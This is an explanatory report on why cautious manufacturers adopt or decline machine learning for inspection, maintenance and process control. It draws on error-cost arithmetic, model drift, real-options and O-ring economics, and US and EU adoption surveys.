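# Why risk-averse manufacturers adopt or reject machine learning on the production line

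## What machine learning does on a production line, and what its errors cost

Machine learning is a way of making software from examples instead of rules written by a programmer. In a factory, the examples may be photographs of good and bad parts, vibration readings from machines that later broke down, or records of temperatures and speeds alongside the quality of the resulting product. A fitting procedure adjusts the program's numerical parameters until its outputs match the examples. The fitted program, called a model, takes a new photograph or reading and returns a label such as "good" or "bad", a probability or another number.

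*2026 Roadmap on Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning for Smart Manufacturing* (Lee, Su and colleagues, 2026) traces automated machining lines that could switch between products back to the late 1960s, and dates the rise of learned models in factories to about 2014. Many manufacturers that trust a robot to weld a car body still hesitate to let a learned model decide whether the weld passes inspection. One explanation is risk aversion, a preference for a more certain result over a less certain one whose average is as good or better. Judging that explanation requires knowing what the models do, how they go wrong and who bears the losses when they do.

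### One part, four places for a model

A fuel injector needle is the slim steel pin that opens and closes the nozzle feeding fuel to an engine. *Region-Aware Multi-View Inspection Using Deep Learning and Domain-Informed Decision Fusion* (Krishnaraj and Chopade, 2026) describes a station that inspects these needles in series production at Bosch Limited in India. The paper covers only the inspection, so this section uses the needle only as an illustration for the steps before it.

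The needle starts as a steel blank and goes to a grinder. Engineers usually find the wheel speed, feed rate and coolant flow by trial and then hold them constant. Quality staff watch a control chart, which plots a measured dimension over time and marks limits that ordinary variation rarely crosses. A chart follows one or a few measurements and shows trouble after it has begun. A learned model can relate many settings at once to defects that appear much later. *Machine Learning-Based Analysis of Critical Process Parameters Influencing Product Quality Defects* (2026), a study from Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden, did this at a foundry that casts powertrain parts for heavy vehicles. It combined data from two machines that make casting cores with the machines' maintenance logs, and identified the settings associated with defective castings.

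While the wheel is cutting, a controller makes small corrections many times a minute. A conventional controller follows a fixed formula. Model predictive control, which is more elaborate, uses equations of the process to forecast the next few moments, picks the best series of adjustments, applies the first one and then forecasts again. Learned models mostly replace these equations where the physics is too complex to write down or too slow to compute. The review *Generative Model Predictive Control in Manufacturing Processes* (2025) finds that such models are only as good as the range of their training data, which limits their usefulness in plants where disturbances and sensor noise are unavoidable.

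Machine learning can also help maintain the grinder itself. *Economics of Manufacturing Machinery Maintenance* (Thomas and Weiss, 2020), a survey by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, distinguishes reactive maintenance (repair after a failure), preventive maintenance (service by the calendar or the cycle count) and predictive maintenance (service when temperature, noise or vibration points to a coming failure). A model that learns to recognize the sound of a failing spindle bearing is used for predictive maintenance. Among the plants surveyed, 45.7% of machine maintenance was still reactive, so in nearly half of cases such a model would replace repair after a breakdown rather than scheduled service.

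The last use is inspection, where a model may replace people, replace older cameras, or work alongside both. In arguing for image-based monitoring, *Deep Vision in Smart Manufacturing* (2026) points out that people get tired and differ in training and eyesight. Older cameras follow rules. For example, they measure how far a component sits from its proper place on a circuit board and compare the distance with a limit. In *Towards Improved Research Methodologies for Industrial AI*, Pfab and Rothering (2025) study a line where such a camera sends every suspect board to a human inspector, who finds no defect in most of them. A learned model placed between the camera and the inspector clears boards that do not need a second look.

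Bosch's station fully replaces manual inspection. It rotates each needle through a full circle in 18 steps, and two cameras photograph it at each step, producing 36 pictures. One model outlines flaws on the seat, where the needle seals. Another sorts pictures of the shaft into normal and defective. The station then applies ten fixed rules, which the engineers took from the plant's existing quality standards, to decide which seat flaws are acceptable. For example, the rules allow at most one mark smaller than 18 by 18 pixels along the sealing line.

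### How the models go wrong

Inspection can pass a defective part, which is called an escape, or reject a good one, which is called a false reject. Krishnaraj and Chopade tested their station on 380 needles, of which 104 were bad. When a single detection in any picture was enough to reject a needle, the station caught all 104 bad needles but also rejected 159 good ones (57.6%). With the ten rules applied to the same model outputs, it still caught all 104 and rejected only 30 good needles (10.9%). With only 104 bad needles, the test can't rule out a low escape rate. A station that missed 3% of bad needles would still catch all 104 about one time in 24.

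The other uses have the same two-sided errors, though they look different on the floor.

| Use of the model | When it misses a real problem | When it raises a false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Visual inspection | A bad needle goes to the engine maker | The plant scraps or rechecks a good needle |
| Failure prediction | The spindle seizes in mid-shift and the line stops | Mechanics replace a sound bearing |
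| Process settings | A run of needles goes out of tolerance | Engineers change settings that worked |
| Direct control | The grinder cuts a bad surface until someone notices | The line slows or halts for nothing |

Overall accuracy doesn't show what a model's errors cost. In Pfab and Rothering's circuit-board data, about 99% of the suspect cases were false alarms by the camera, so a dummy program that called every case a false alarm was 99.2% accurate but missed every real defect.

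A model that passes its test can also become less accurate later because of drift, which is a change in materials, machines, lighting or sensors. For the needle, drift might be steel from a new supplier, a worn wheel that leaves a different pattern of scratches, or an ageing lamp. Pfab and Rothering measured the effect of drift by splitting their data by date. They built models on the earlier half and required them to let through no more than 1% of defects while saving inspectors at least 40% of the checks. Two models met both targets, on average, on a random sample from the same period. On the later half, one let through between 5% and 9% of defects and the other between 10% and 15%, starting with the first batch. The saving in inspectors' time mostly held up, so the system would have seemed to be working well from the shop floor.

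These results come from one dataset and a few fairly simple model types, and they varied a good deal from run to run even before the drift. A more general problem is that noticing a rise in escapes requires somebody to know which boards were really defective, and the purpose of the system is to stop people from checking them. Pfab and Rothering suggest having people recheck a random sample, which gives up some of the savings.

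Regular retraining is the obvious remedy for drift. It may help a model adapt to changes in the factory, but the retrained model is no longer the one that engineers tested. Many plants prefer a frozen model, whose parameters engineers fix after testing, even though it can't adapt in this way.

### How much a plant lets a model do

The same model can carry very different risks depending on how the plant uses its output. In shadow mode, the model runs beside the existing process without affecting production. A needle inspection station, for example, photographs every needle and logs its verdicts, but the human inspector's decision stands. In advisory mode, the model makes a recommendation and a person decides, so the screen may circle a scratch, but the inspector chooses whether to reject the needle. In a closed loop, the model's output changes the machine or process with no person in between,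 for example by sending a needle to the scrap bin or adjusting the grinder's feed based on a predicted dimension.

A plant can make a closed loop less dependent on the model in two ways. With abstention, the model marks a doubtful needle "undecided" and the needle goes to a person or another test. With a fallback, a conventional controller or procedure takes over when the model fails or operates outside its tested range. For needles, the fallback might be an inspector with a microscope, so the plant would have to keep paying someone who can do the job by eye.

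### Why a miss and a false alarm cost different amounts

A false reject at the needle station wastes one needle, or takes a minute of somebody's time if the plant rechecks its rejects. *Evaluating Anomaly Detectors for Simulated Highly Imbalanced Industrial Classification Problems* (2026) explains that which error matters more depends on what happens after screening. If a more accurate second check follows the model, that check can catch defects the model missed, and wasting good parts may be the bigger worry. If the product leaves the factory straight after screening, nothing catches those defects. The paper's example is a test for dangerous bacteria in food, where a miss could put a customer in hospital.

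A stopped line costs more than scrap. Thomas and Weiss estimated that preventable maintenance problems cost US makers of discrete goods, such as machines, vehicles and furniture, $119.1 billion in 2016. Lost sales made up $100.2 billion of that, idle labour and equipment $18.1 billion, and defective products only $0.8 billion. They scaled these figures up from 70 survey responses, and the 90% confidence interval for idle labour and equipment runs from $9.4 billion to $29.5 billion, so the proportions are more reliable than the totals. From the same survey, they estimated that maintenance problems caused about 16 injuries per million employees, but they did not convert these into dollars.

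Stoppages can also spread to other organisations. In 2025 a cyberattack shut Jaguar Land Rover factories for more than a month. They normally build about 1,000 cars a day, according to Hallam's *Jaguar cyberattack the UK's most expensive to date* (2025). The Cyber Monitoring Centre, a British body that grades such events, estimated that the attack cost the UK economy about £1.9 billion and affected more than 5,000 organisations, according to CIR Magazine's *JLR cyber attack may cost UK economy £1.9bn*. Machine learning played no part in the stoppage, but the case shows how much a plant manager has at stake in anything that could halt the line.

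An escape costs more the further the part gets before someone finds the defect. If the engine maker finds one bad needle in a box, it may send back the whole box, and the supplier then pays to sort it. If the part reaches the public, the manufacturer may have to recall the product, as happened with Chevrolet's Bolt electric car. The Bolt's battery cells became dangerous only when they had both a torn anode and a folded separator, and Popular Science's *The enormous cost of the Bolt EV recall is falling on LG* reported 13 fires. Fortune's *GM will spend 1 billion to recall all Chevy Bolts* (2021) counted 69,000 cars in a first recall and about 73,000 in a second. General Motors (2021) later put the charges at $2.0 billion, roughly $14,000 a car, and announced that its supplier LG would cover $1.9 billion of them. Thirteen fires in about 142,000 cars is a rate of one in 11,000, which is far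 too low for a test on 380 parts to detect.

Because some errors cost much more than others, a firm that weighs errors by cost may reasonably prefer a process that makes more errors if they are cheap ones.

### Why factories prize repeatability

If a grinder cuts every needle two microns too thick, the operator can easily correct it by shifting the setting two microns. A grinder whose error varies unpredictably is much worse, even if its average is perfect. Most factory engineering aims to eliminate this variation, and equipment that behaves the same way every day is valuable for its consistency as well as its average accuracy.

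Long equipment lives reinforce manufacturers' caution. In *Navigating Ethical AI Challenges in the Industrial Sector*, Tan and Hoffmann (2026), who work in research at the automation company ABB, describe customers who expect hardware and software to run reliably and deterministically for five to ten years or more. They say AI brings these customers variable output, uncertain behaviour over its lifetime and possibly variable running costs. They add that operators and maintenance technicians will switch a system off at the first false output they cannot explain. These claims rest on professional experience rather than measurement, and not every model is equally variable. An inspection model that is no longer updated will normally give the same result for the same picture every time, but nobody can fully predict its result for a slightly different picture.

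Thin profit margins also make false rejects harder to absorb. Suppose a needle maker keeps five cents of every dollar of sales as profit. Scrapping one good needle then wipes out the profit on nineteen others, and a false-reject rate of 10.9% would make the whole business unprofitable unless someone rechecked the rejects. The maker may also find it hard to spread the cost of a model across all its lines, because a model trained on data from one machine, line or factory often performs poorly on another, as Lee and colleagues note.

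Customers in many industries audit the process as well as the parts. Before a system goes into use, they expect validation, which is documented proof that it does its stated job to a stated standard. They also expect change control, which requires the plant to record and assess any change to a validated process and retest if necessary. A fixed limit on a drawing suits these requirements because an auditor can read it. The design of Bosch's station follows from the same demand. Learned models find the marks on the seat, and the station then applies explicit rules to judge which marks matter. Bosch's engineers made these rules by converting the drawing's tolerances from millimetres into pixels with a calibration target. Krishnaraj and Chopade defend the rules over a further learned model, arguing that they keep every rejection traceable.

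### Risk-averse, slow and uninformed

A plant without a learned model may have any of several reasons, and from outside they look alike.

A risk-averse manager knows roughly how much the model would save and how often it would fail, agrees that it is better on average, and still prefers the more predictable process. More evidence about average performance will not change this manager's mind, but limiting the worst loss might, for example if a supplier or insurer agrees to pay for a recall.

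Managers who are merely slow to adopt machine learning have no objection to it. They may be waiting for the plant's old cameras to wear out, for a year's worth of labelled pictures, or for the next customer audit, and they will adopt it once the wait is over.

Some plants probably cannot say what they would gain or lose from machine learning, since even specialists have had little evidence. Thomas and Weiss found that the benefits of moving from one style of maintenance to another were poorly documented, with much of the literature consisting of case studies and anecdotes. In their own survey, among plants that did less than half their maintenance reactively, those that relied most on prediction had 15% less downtime and an 87% lower defect rate. But this kind of survey cannot show whether prediction caused the difference, because well-run plants may be more likely to adopt it. *Maintenance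 Costs and Advanced Maintenance Techniques in Manufacturing Machinery*, their later journal version, still opens by describing the costs and benefits as "not well understood".

A fourth kind of refusal is easily mistaken for risk aversion. A manager who rejected Pfab and Rothering's circuit-board models, guessing that escapes would rise to ten times the target, would have been right about the average result rather than averse to risk.

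Fear of a rare disaster can also lead a manufacturer to adopt machine learning. Contaminated metal in jet engines cost the aerospace group RTX $5.4 billion, according to AviationPros' *Pratt & Whitney Parent Company RTX Out $5.4B After Contaminants Found*. Afterward, RTX executive Christopher Calio called the defect "incredibly rare" and announced investment in machine learning to search the company's thousands of inspection records for early signs of trouble. The model would add a check without removing any, so a very cautious firm can want it for the same reason that it refuses to let a model replace its inspectors.

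## Why a cautious firm may decline a model that is better on average

A risk-neutral firm cares only about its average profit, not about how widely that profit might vary. Even such a firm can have good reasons to turn down a model that beats its present process in tests. The model may get worse without anyone noticing, the firm may gain by waiting a year, or one less reliable step may spoil the work of all the others. Other firms may also dislike uncertainty itself, which is risk aversion in the strict sense. The numbers below are illustrative except where a named paper supplies them.

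### Unequal error costs and unnoticed drift

Suppose a plant makes 1,000,000 parts a year, of which 0.1% are defective. An escape costs $2,000 and a false reject costs $5. The plant's yearly cost of inspection errors is

N × [d × (1 − s) × E + (1 − d) × f × R]

where N is the number of parts, d the defective share, s the share of defects that inspection catches, f the share of good parts that it rejects, E the cost of an escape and R the cost of a false reject. The old inspection catches 90% of defects and rejects 0.5% of good parts. A learned model catches 97% and rejects 2%.

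| | Escapes | False rejects | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old inspection | 100 | 4,995 | about $225,000 |
| Model, working as tested | 30 | 19,980 | about $160,000 |
| Model, after drift to a 60% catch rate, all year | 400 | 19,980 | about $900,000 |

The model makes nearly four times as many mistakes as the old inspection but saves $65,000 a year, because it avoids 70 expensive mistakes and adds about 15,000 cheap false rejects. If a false reject cost more than about $9.35, the old inspection would be cheaper even without drift.

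Now suppose there is a 10% chance that the catch rate falls to 60% at the start of the year and nobody notices until the end. This drift would add $740,000 to the cost of a bad year, or $74,000 on average, raising the model's expected cost to about $234,000. Even a risk-neutral plant should then keep the old inspection. If monitoring finds the drift within a month, the drift adds only one-twelfth as much, the expected cost drops to about $166,000, and the model is again cheaper on average than the old inspection.

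The answer depends on how far drift lowers the catch rate. In Pfab and Rothering's circuit-board data, the worst model missed up to 15% of defects after drift. If drift lowered the catch rate only to 85%, the model would stay cheaper than the old inspection as long as the chance of drift going unnoticed all year was below 27%. If the catch rate fell to 60%, that limit would be about 9%.

The model also keeps its cost advantage only if the plant can monitor it for less than about $59,000 a year. If people rechecked a random tenth of the parts that the model passes, about 8,200 a month, they would find three or four escapes a month after drift, compared with about one every four months before. At 60 cents each, the rechecks would use up the whole saving. Running a tray of known bad parts past the camera every shift is much cheaper, but it would reveal only problems such as a failing lamp, not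 a new kind of scratch that no part on the tray has.

Checking and rework are also central to recent economic models of AI adoption. *From Hype to ROI* (2026), which values language models in IT and security operations, treats accuracy and the cost of correcting errors as more decisive than the price of the model. In *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026), the cost of handing a task to an AI is the cost of running the AI, checking its output, and redoing the task whenever a check finds an error. Suppose a task costs $10 by hand and $1 by AI, the AI gets it right 60% of the time, and a $4 check finds every error. Handing over the task costs 1 + 4 + 0.4 × 10 = $9, so the firm does it. If the check costs $6, the total is $11 and the firm keeps the task. This formula leaves out errors that the check misses, which the paper counts as lower quality. At an inspection station those errors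 are the escapes, so they would make up most of the cost.

A plant may also lose information when it hands decisions to a model. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) cites a 2020 result by Athey and colleagues that workers have less reason to gather information when an AI usually decides. A firm may therefore do better to leave the decision with people even if the AI predicts more accurately. For example, an inspector who no longer decides anything may not mention that the new steel scratches differently, which might have been the plant's best warning of drift.

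A firm may know how reliable a model is on average without knowing where it fails. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (Gans, 2026) gives the example of a bridge whose spans are alternately 2 and 8 metres long, and longer spans are more dangerous. The average span is 5 metres, but a person crossing spends 80% of the walk on long spans, so the average span underfoot is 6.8 metres. Someone who can tolerate only 6 metres is right to stay off the bridge, even though its average span is below that limit. In the formal version, the spans are gaps between cases the model has learned, and its expected error grows with the size of the gap. Someone who can't see the gaps should demand a model twice as good as a simple average over gaps would suggest.

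Gans also shows that if users can see where a model's gaps are, they can use it only where it is reliable. In a factory, abstention shows them the gaps, provided that the model returns "undecided" on the parts it would have got wrong. Gans had chatbots in mind, but an inspection model that has seen few examples of some kinds of flaw has a similar problem.

### The value of waiting

Suppose a system costs 100 and will turn out to be worth either 250 or nothing, with equal chance. Investing now is worth 0.5 × 250 − 100 = 25 on average. If the plant can learn the outcome by waiting a year, it will invest only in the good case. At 10% interest, waiting is worth 0.5 × (250 − 100) ÷ 1.1, or about 68. A risk-neutral plant would therefore decline to invest now, despite the positive average return, because waiting is worth more.

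This theory is usually associated with the economists Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck. *The Value of Waiting to Invest* (1982) had already shown that the rule "invest if benefits exceed costs" leaves out the value of the option to wait. *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment* (Pindyck, 1990) uses the example of an $800 factory that makes one widget a year, which sells for $100 now and will sell for either $150 or $50 from next year on. Building now is worth $300 and waiting a year is worth $386, so the firm should wait. Pindyck assumes that investors can diversify away all of the risk, and shows that hedging against the price change would not alter the decision. The firm should build now if the choice were now or never, or if the factory cost less than $642, because the income lost by waiting would then outweigh the benefit of learning next year's price.

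Waiting is valuable only if the firm can't get its money back. In the example with a cost of 100, investing now would be as good as waiting if the plant could sell a failed system for 95 a year later. A plant might recover part of the price of a camera, but it could hardly sell its labelled pictures, wiring or validation documents. Renting avoids some of this problem. In *Sunk Costs and Real Options in Antitrust* (Pindyck, 2005), a firm considering a new market would pay up to about 22 per period if it could stop when demand collapsed, but only about 17 if it had to commit to both periods. A plant that refuses to buy an inspection system might therefore agree to lease it.

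Waiting also helps only if the firm learns something from it. The 2005 paper distinguishes information that arrives with time, such as next year's oil price, from information that a firm gets by watching others. If every firm waits for the others to go first, nobody invests. Some information comes only from investing, which is a reason to start early. In a separate paper that uses nuclear power plants as its example, Pindyck calls the uncertainty that only investing can resolve technical uncertainty, because a builder finds out how much time and material a project needs only by building it. Much of the uncertainty about a learned model is probably of this type, because models transfer poorly between lines, so a plant can learn fairly little from a rival's success.

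A pilot lets a plant learn about a system without committing to it. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (Tewari, 2026) compares deploying AI now, running a pilot and waiting, for a risk-neutral firm that expects AI to improve. A system installed today captures only part of the later improvement. In one example, the value of AI is 1 today and will average 1.8 next year. If the installed system captures 20% of the improvement, deploying now is worth −0.098, waiting 0.014 and a pilot 0.117. Deploying now becomes the best choice when the system captures more than about 48%, and at 80% it is worth 0.358.

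Tewari's numbers are illustrative and come from someone who works for an investment firm that focuses on AI, but the mechanism fits factories well. A plant that has to validate every update to a frozen model will benefit little from later improvements, so faster progress in AI could make it less willing to install a model today. It might run several models in shadow mode and install none of them.

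### Chains of steps

Kremer (1993), in *The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development*, considers products that need many tasks to go right. Leaving capital aside, expected output is proportional to the product of the tasks' qualities, q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ, where each q is the share of the product's value that survives that task. If each of 100 steps succeeds 99% of the time, only about 37% of products come out right (0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37), compared with about 90% if each step succeeds 99.9% of the time. Kremer assumes that firms are risk-neutral and that mistakes at different steps are independent.

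Suppose a plant starts a million units a year, each worth $50 when finished, and each of its 100 steps succeeds 99.9% of the time. A learned model could control one step and save 40 cents a unit in labour, but that step would then succeed only 99% of the time. The plant would lose about 8,150 good units, worth $408,000, to save $400,000, so it should reject the model. An accountant who counted only the extra blanks spoiled at that step, at $5 each, would put the loss at $45,000 and recommend the model.

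Refusing a model can be a sign that a plant is well run, because a less reliable plant should accept the same model. If the less reliable plant's other 99 steps each succeed 99% of the time, most of the units the model spoils would have failed anyway. The plant loses only about 3,330 good units, worth $166,000, and still saves $400,000.

A step's position in the production process matters too. In a version of Kremer's model where workers can spot a spoiled item and stop working on it, mistakes at later stages destroy more value, so the most reliable workers are assigned to those stages. Kremer's example is Rembrandt, who left the canvas and most of a figure to assistants but painted the face and hands himself. By the same reasoning, a plant would try a new model on a cheap blank before using it on a nearly finished engine.

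A firm may also need to automate several tasks together or none. Gans and Goldfarb (2026), in *O-Ring Automation*, find that this can happen when task qualities multiply, even if the machines improve smoothly. Demirer, Horton and colleagues (2026), in *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work*, show how it can also happen when a person checks only the last of a run of AI steps. In one example, a step takes 8 units of a worker's time by hand. Checking one AI attempt takes 6 units, and the AI succeeds 70% of the time and retries until it does. Using the AI therefore takes 6 ÷ 0.7, or about 8.6 units on average, so the firm does the step by hand. But two such steps in a row, with one check at the end, take 6 ÷ 0.49, or about 12.2 units on average, compared with 16 by hand, so the firm uses the AI for both. If a step that the AI does badly separates the two, the firm does everything by hand.

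Demirer and colleagues tested their predictions on occupational task lists and business processes, and found that AI use does cluster in neighbouring steps. Mistakes are harder to undo in physical production than in their model. For example, a grinder can't redo a needle that it has cut too thin.

### Risk aversion proper

If the chance of a year of unnoticed drift in the inspection example falls from 10% to 5%, the model's expected cost falls to about $197,000. That is less than the old inspection's $225,000, so a risk-neutral plant would install the model. A cautious one might still decline it because of the 5% chance of a $900,000 bill.

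Economists describe a person's attitude to such a gamble by its certainty equivalent, the guaranteed amount that the person considers equally good. If u(x) is the value the person places on having x dollars, the certainty equivalent C satisfies u(C) = average of u(x) over the possible outcomes. A common choice for u is the logarithm, under which halving one's money lowers u by as much as doubling it raises u.

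Suppose the plant is its owner's only asset and earns $1,000,000 a year before the cost of inspection errors. The old inspection leaves a steady $775,000. The model leaves $840,000 in 19 years out of 20 and $100,000 in the other, for an average of $803,000. With logarithmic utility, the certainty equivalent of the model's income is 840,000^0.95 × 100,000^0.05, or about $755,000. That is less than $775,000, so the owner keeps the old inspection and gives up $28,000 a year on average.

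An equally risk-averse owner with another $5 million elsewhere would install the model, because the bad year would take only a small part of the owner's wealth. For the owner with one plant, risk aversion changes the decision only if the chance of drift is between about 4% and 9%. Below that range this owner would also install the model, and above it a risk-neutral firm would also refuse. If monitoring finds drift within a month, even the bad year costs slightly less than the old inspection, so no degree of risk aversion would justify refusing.

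Many manufacturers have owners whose money is mostly in one business. Panousi and Papanikolaou (2012), in *Investment, Idiosyncratic Risk, and Ownership*, found that firms invest less when the risk specific to the firm rises, and that the drop is larger where managers own more of the firm. The drop is smaller where executives receive options rather than shares, or where institutions hold much of the stock. This is fairly good evidence of risk aversion, because another explanation, that uncertainty makes it worth waiting to invest, doesn't obviously depend on who owns the shares. But the study concerns investment in general, not machine learning.

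Managers may also be more cautious than their companies would like. Conversable Economist's *Are Firms Too Risk-Averse?* (2020) describes a McKinsey survey that asked 1,500 managers about a $100 million investment that would either return $400 million or lose everything. A risk-neutral manager would accept up to a 75% chance of loss. The managers surveyed would accept only 18%, so they wanted an expected profit of $228 million. They were just as cautious about a $10 million investment, where aversion to losing the company's money should have been weaker, so fear of blame for a failed project seems a better explanation.

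Fear of blame can lead even a risk-neutral manager to refuse a better model. Suppose the manager earns a bonus if the model works and suffers a career setback worth 20 bonuses if it fails publicly. At a 5% chance of failure, the expected gain is 0.95 bonuses and the expected loss is 1, so the manager refuses. The manager faces no such penalty for defects that the old inspection misses, because the manager never chose it. Someone who saw only the plant's decision would conclude that the firm is risk-averse.

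### Does competition weed out caution?

If excessive caution costs money, bolder rivals should be able to undercut cautious firms and eventually replace them. Blume and Easley support this view with a model of an economy where firms grow only by reinvesting their earnings. Under reasonable conditions, only profit-maximising firms survive in the model.

This objection applies to risk aversion and blame, but not to the other reasons. A firm that refuses the model because of drift, the value of waiting or a fragile chain is maximising profit, so competition rewards the refusal.

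Competition may not drive out even a truly risk-averse firm. *Profit Maximization and the Market Selection Hypothesis* (Dutta and Radner, 1999) models an entrepreneur who raises money for a risky business. An entrepreneur who maximises expected dividends is certain to fail eventually, because paying out so much cash leaves too little to get through a run of bad years. Some entrepreneurs who behave differently have a chance of surviving forever. The owner of the single plant loses about 3.6% of profit by refusing the model, but rivals might take many years to exploit that handicap. A rival that accepts the model has a 5% chance each year of losing most of its profit.

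Competition can also encourage adoption more directly. Holmes, Levine and Schmitz (2008), in *Monopoly and the Incentive to Innovate When Adoption Involves Switchover Disruptions*, point out that a firm installing new technology may lose sales while it switches over, and that lost sales cost more when profit margins are high. Losing 10,000 sales costs $20,000 at a margin of $2 a unit and $200,000 at a margin of $20. Firms that face little competition therefore have more reason to leave a working line alone, whatever their attitude to risk.

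### Telling the reasons apart

Insurance helps show whether a firm's reason for refusing the model is risk or average cost. Suppose an insurer covers the extra cost of drift for a premium equal to the average loss. With a 5% chance of drift, the premium is $37,000 and the model costs a fixed $197,000, so the owner of the single plant should accept. With a 10% chance, the premium is $74,000 and the total is $234,000. The owner should still refuse, because insurance at a fair price makes the cost predictable without lowering its average.

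Other offers should sway firms that refuse for other reasons:

| Reason for refusing | Offer that should change the decision | Pattern to expect across plants |
|---|---|---|
| Error costs and drift | Cheap monitoring that finds drift quickly | More refusals where no later test would reveal a rise in escapes |
| Value of waiting | A refund if the system fails, or an offer that expires | Many trials and few installations, especially where updates need new validation |
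| Chain of steps | A more reliable model, or one package for several neighbouring steps | More refusals where the other steps rarely fail |
| Risk aversion | Fairly priced insurance | More refusals where the owners have most of their wealth in the firm |
| Fear of blame | Head office takes responsibility for the decision | Plant managers refuse models that head office would accept |

A plant may have several of these reasons at once, and some offers would address more than one. A refund, for instance, would also attract a risk-averse owner.

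Models of adoption can also fail to distinguish a firm that expects frequent failures from one that dreads rare ones. In *The Human-AI Substitution Principle* (2026), firms compare the cost of human work with the price of AI plus its reliability, compliance and reputation risks, weighted by how sensitive the firm is to risk. The model takes the size of the risks and the weights as given, so both firms can have the same adjusted cost. Telling them apart requires knowing how often models fail at each plant and what a failure costs, as well as what the plant decided.

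## What national and industry surveys say about use and reasons for non-use

The most detailed official count of AI in factories comes from a mandatory US Census Bureau survey of manufacturing plants covering 2021. Plant managers usually fill in the survey, which defined AI as any machine-based system that learns about its surroundings and uses what it learns to predict, recommend or decide. The survey asked whether plants relied on AI in any of six functions, such as quality control, equipment maintenance and sales forecasting, and whether they used particular technologies, such as machine vision. Of about 28,500 plants, 22.8% reported some use (McElheran, Yang and colleagues, 2026, *The Adoption of Industrial AI in America*).

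*The Rise of Industrial AI in America* (McElheran, Yang and colleagues, 2025), a longer paper by the same team, reports that 68% of plants responded and that most users relied on AI only lightly. The measured share of users depends heavily on which technologies the survey counts as AI. It fell to 13% for the same plants in the same year when the researchers counted only the technologies on an older, shorter Census list.

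Older methods of prediction were far more common than AI. About 65% of plants used predictive analytics, which the Bureau defined as statistical or algorithmic models that forecast unknown events from past and present data. At least 42% of plants therefore used predictive analytics but no AI. Managers in those plants were already willing to act on a computer's forecast, so a general dislike of prediction can't explain why they had no AI.

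The line between AI and predictive analytics is least clear for frozen models, the kind that cautious plants prefer. When the Bureau tested the questions, managers separated the two by whether the algorithm learns on its own. A frozen model stops learning before it is installed, so some managers may have counted it as ordinary analytics. The question that names machine vision should have caught some of these systems. McElheran and colleagues also excluded technologies that a plant was only testing or piloting from their score of how much AI it used, so a vision model in shadow mode would not raise the score.

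### Which plants adopt

Larger plants and plants that bought cloud computing used more AI, while spending on a plant's own computers and servers made no difference. Plants that used more predictive analytics also tended to use more AI, but the link was loose. A plant one standard deviation above average in predictive analytics scored only 0.39 standard deviations higher on AI.

Plants that closely tracked production targets and performance indicators used more AI, while those that tied pay to targets, promoted people on performance and quickly dismissed or moved weak performers used less. Plants with high productivity in 2019 were no more likely to use AI in 2021, which McElheran and colleagues take as a sign that organisational readiness is a key barrier.

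These patterns fit several theories. A large plant can spread the cost of a trained model over more parts, and a large firm can more easily survive a bad year, so both economies of scale and risk aversion predict the effect of size. Renting cloud computing should appeal to a firm that fears sunk costs, because a plant can stop paying if a model fails, but plants may also rent it because many AI tools run there. The theory of fragile chains predicts that plants whose other steps rarely fail will reject machine learning more often, and the finding on process management seems to contradict this. However, the AI score includes uses such as sales forecasting, which cannot spoil a part, so the finding is a poor test of that theory.

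Low adoption is also normal for factory equipment. Goldschlag, of the Economic Innovation Group, a US policy organisation, notes that 12% of US manufacturing plants used robots in 2021, sixty years after the first industrial robot was installed. AI has spread quickly by comparison.

### How much AI reaches the production line

Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, runs a yearly survey of firms with at least ten employees. AI World's *The real obstacle to AI in European businesses is not the technology* (2026), which draws on Eurostat's *The use of artificial intelligence technologies in the European Union* (2026), reports a 2025 sample of about 157,000 firms in nearly all sectors. Of these, 20% used at least one AI technology; the share was 55% among large firms and 17% among small ones. Eurostat expanded its list of technologies from seven to eight that year, so part of the increase in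 use since 2024 comes from the new definition.

In 2024, 10.6% of EU manufacturers used AI, up from about 7% in 2021, according to the OECD's *AI in manufacturing*. Use ranged from 26% in pharmaceuticals and 25% in electronics to 7% in food processing and 6% in textiles and clothing. But only 2.8% of manufacturers used AI for production processes, a category that includes predictive maintenance and quality control. Even among pharmaceutical firms, the share was only 7.6%. More manufacturers used AI to analyse text (4.6%) than to recognise images (2.7%).

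The most recent American figures come from the U.S. Census Bureau's Business Trends and Outlook Survey, which asks a rotating sample of firms every two weeks whether they used AI in the last two weeks. Until September 2025 the question covered AI use in "producing goods or services". The Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) explains that this wording was meant to leave out simple tasks such as drafting emails. On 17 November 2025 the Bureau changed the wording to "any of its business functions".

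The share of all US firms reporting AI use rose from 10% in September to 17.3% in November. Among manufacturers it rose by 7.5 percentage points, or 159%, as Allen (2026) reports in *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, which implies an increase from about 4.7% to 12.2%. Almost all of this must come from the survey's new wording, because nothing in the earlier series suggests such a large rise in two months. A government shutdown also stopped the survey from 1 October to 13 November, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Business Trends and Outlook Survey Methodology V6*, so the two series don't overlap and a correction can't be calculated from them. Joining them in one chart would greatly overstate the growth in AI use.

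The break helps show where manufacturers use AI. If 4.7% used it in production and 12.2% used it anywhere, roughly three in five of those using AI did not use it in production. In the EU, about three in four did not. Goldschlag puts the standard error of the American sector estimates at 1 to 3 percentage points, so the American ratio is approximate, but both surveys suggest that most manufacturers with AI don't use it in production.

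Since then the series on all business functions has kept rising. Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, a consultancy's chart of the Census data, shows 24.6% of all US firms using AI between 21 September and 4 October 2026. In November 2025 manufacturers had expected their rate of AI use to rise by 5 to 6 points within six months. Following an executive order, the Bureau changed the wording again from 19 October 2026 and now asks about "Super Intelligence or SI (formerly referred to as Artificial Intelligence or AI)", as Willison (2026) describes in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*. The new examples include computer vision for quality control, which might lead some manufacturers to report systems they had not thought to include.

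Surveys found that 23% of American manufacturing plants used AI in 2021 and about 5% of firms did in September 2025, but the two figures are not directly comparable. The plants in the 2021 sample had about 170 employees on average, whereas 57% of all US firms have fewer than five. The 2021 questionnaire also listed functions and technologies one by one, which helps managers remember uses such as software in the maintenance system. The newer survey has one general question about use in the last two weeks.

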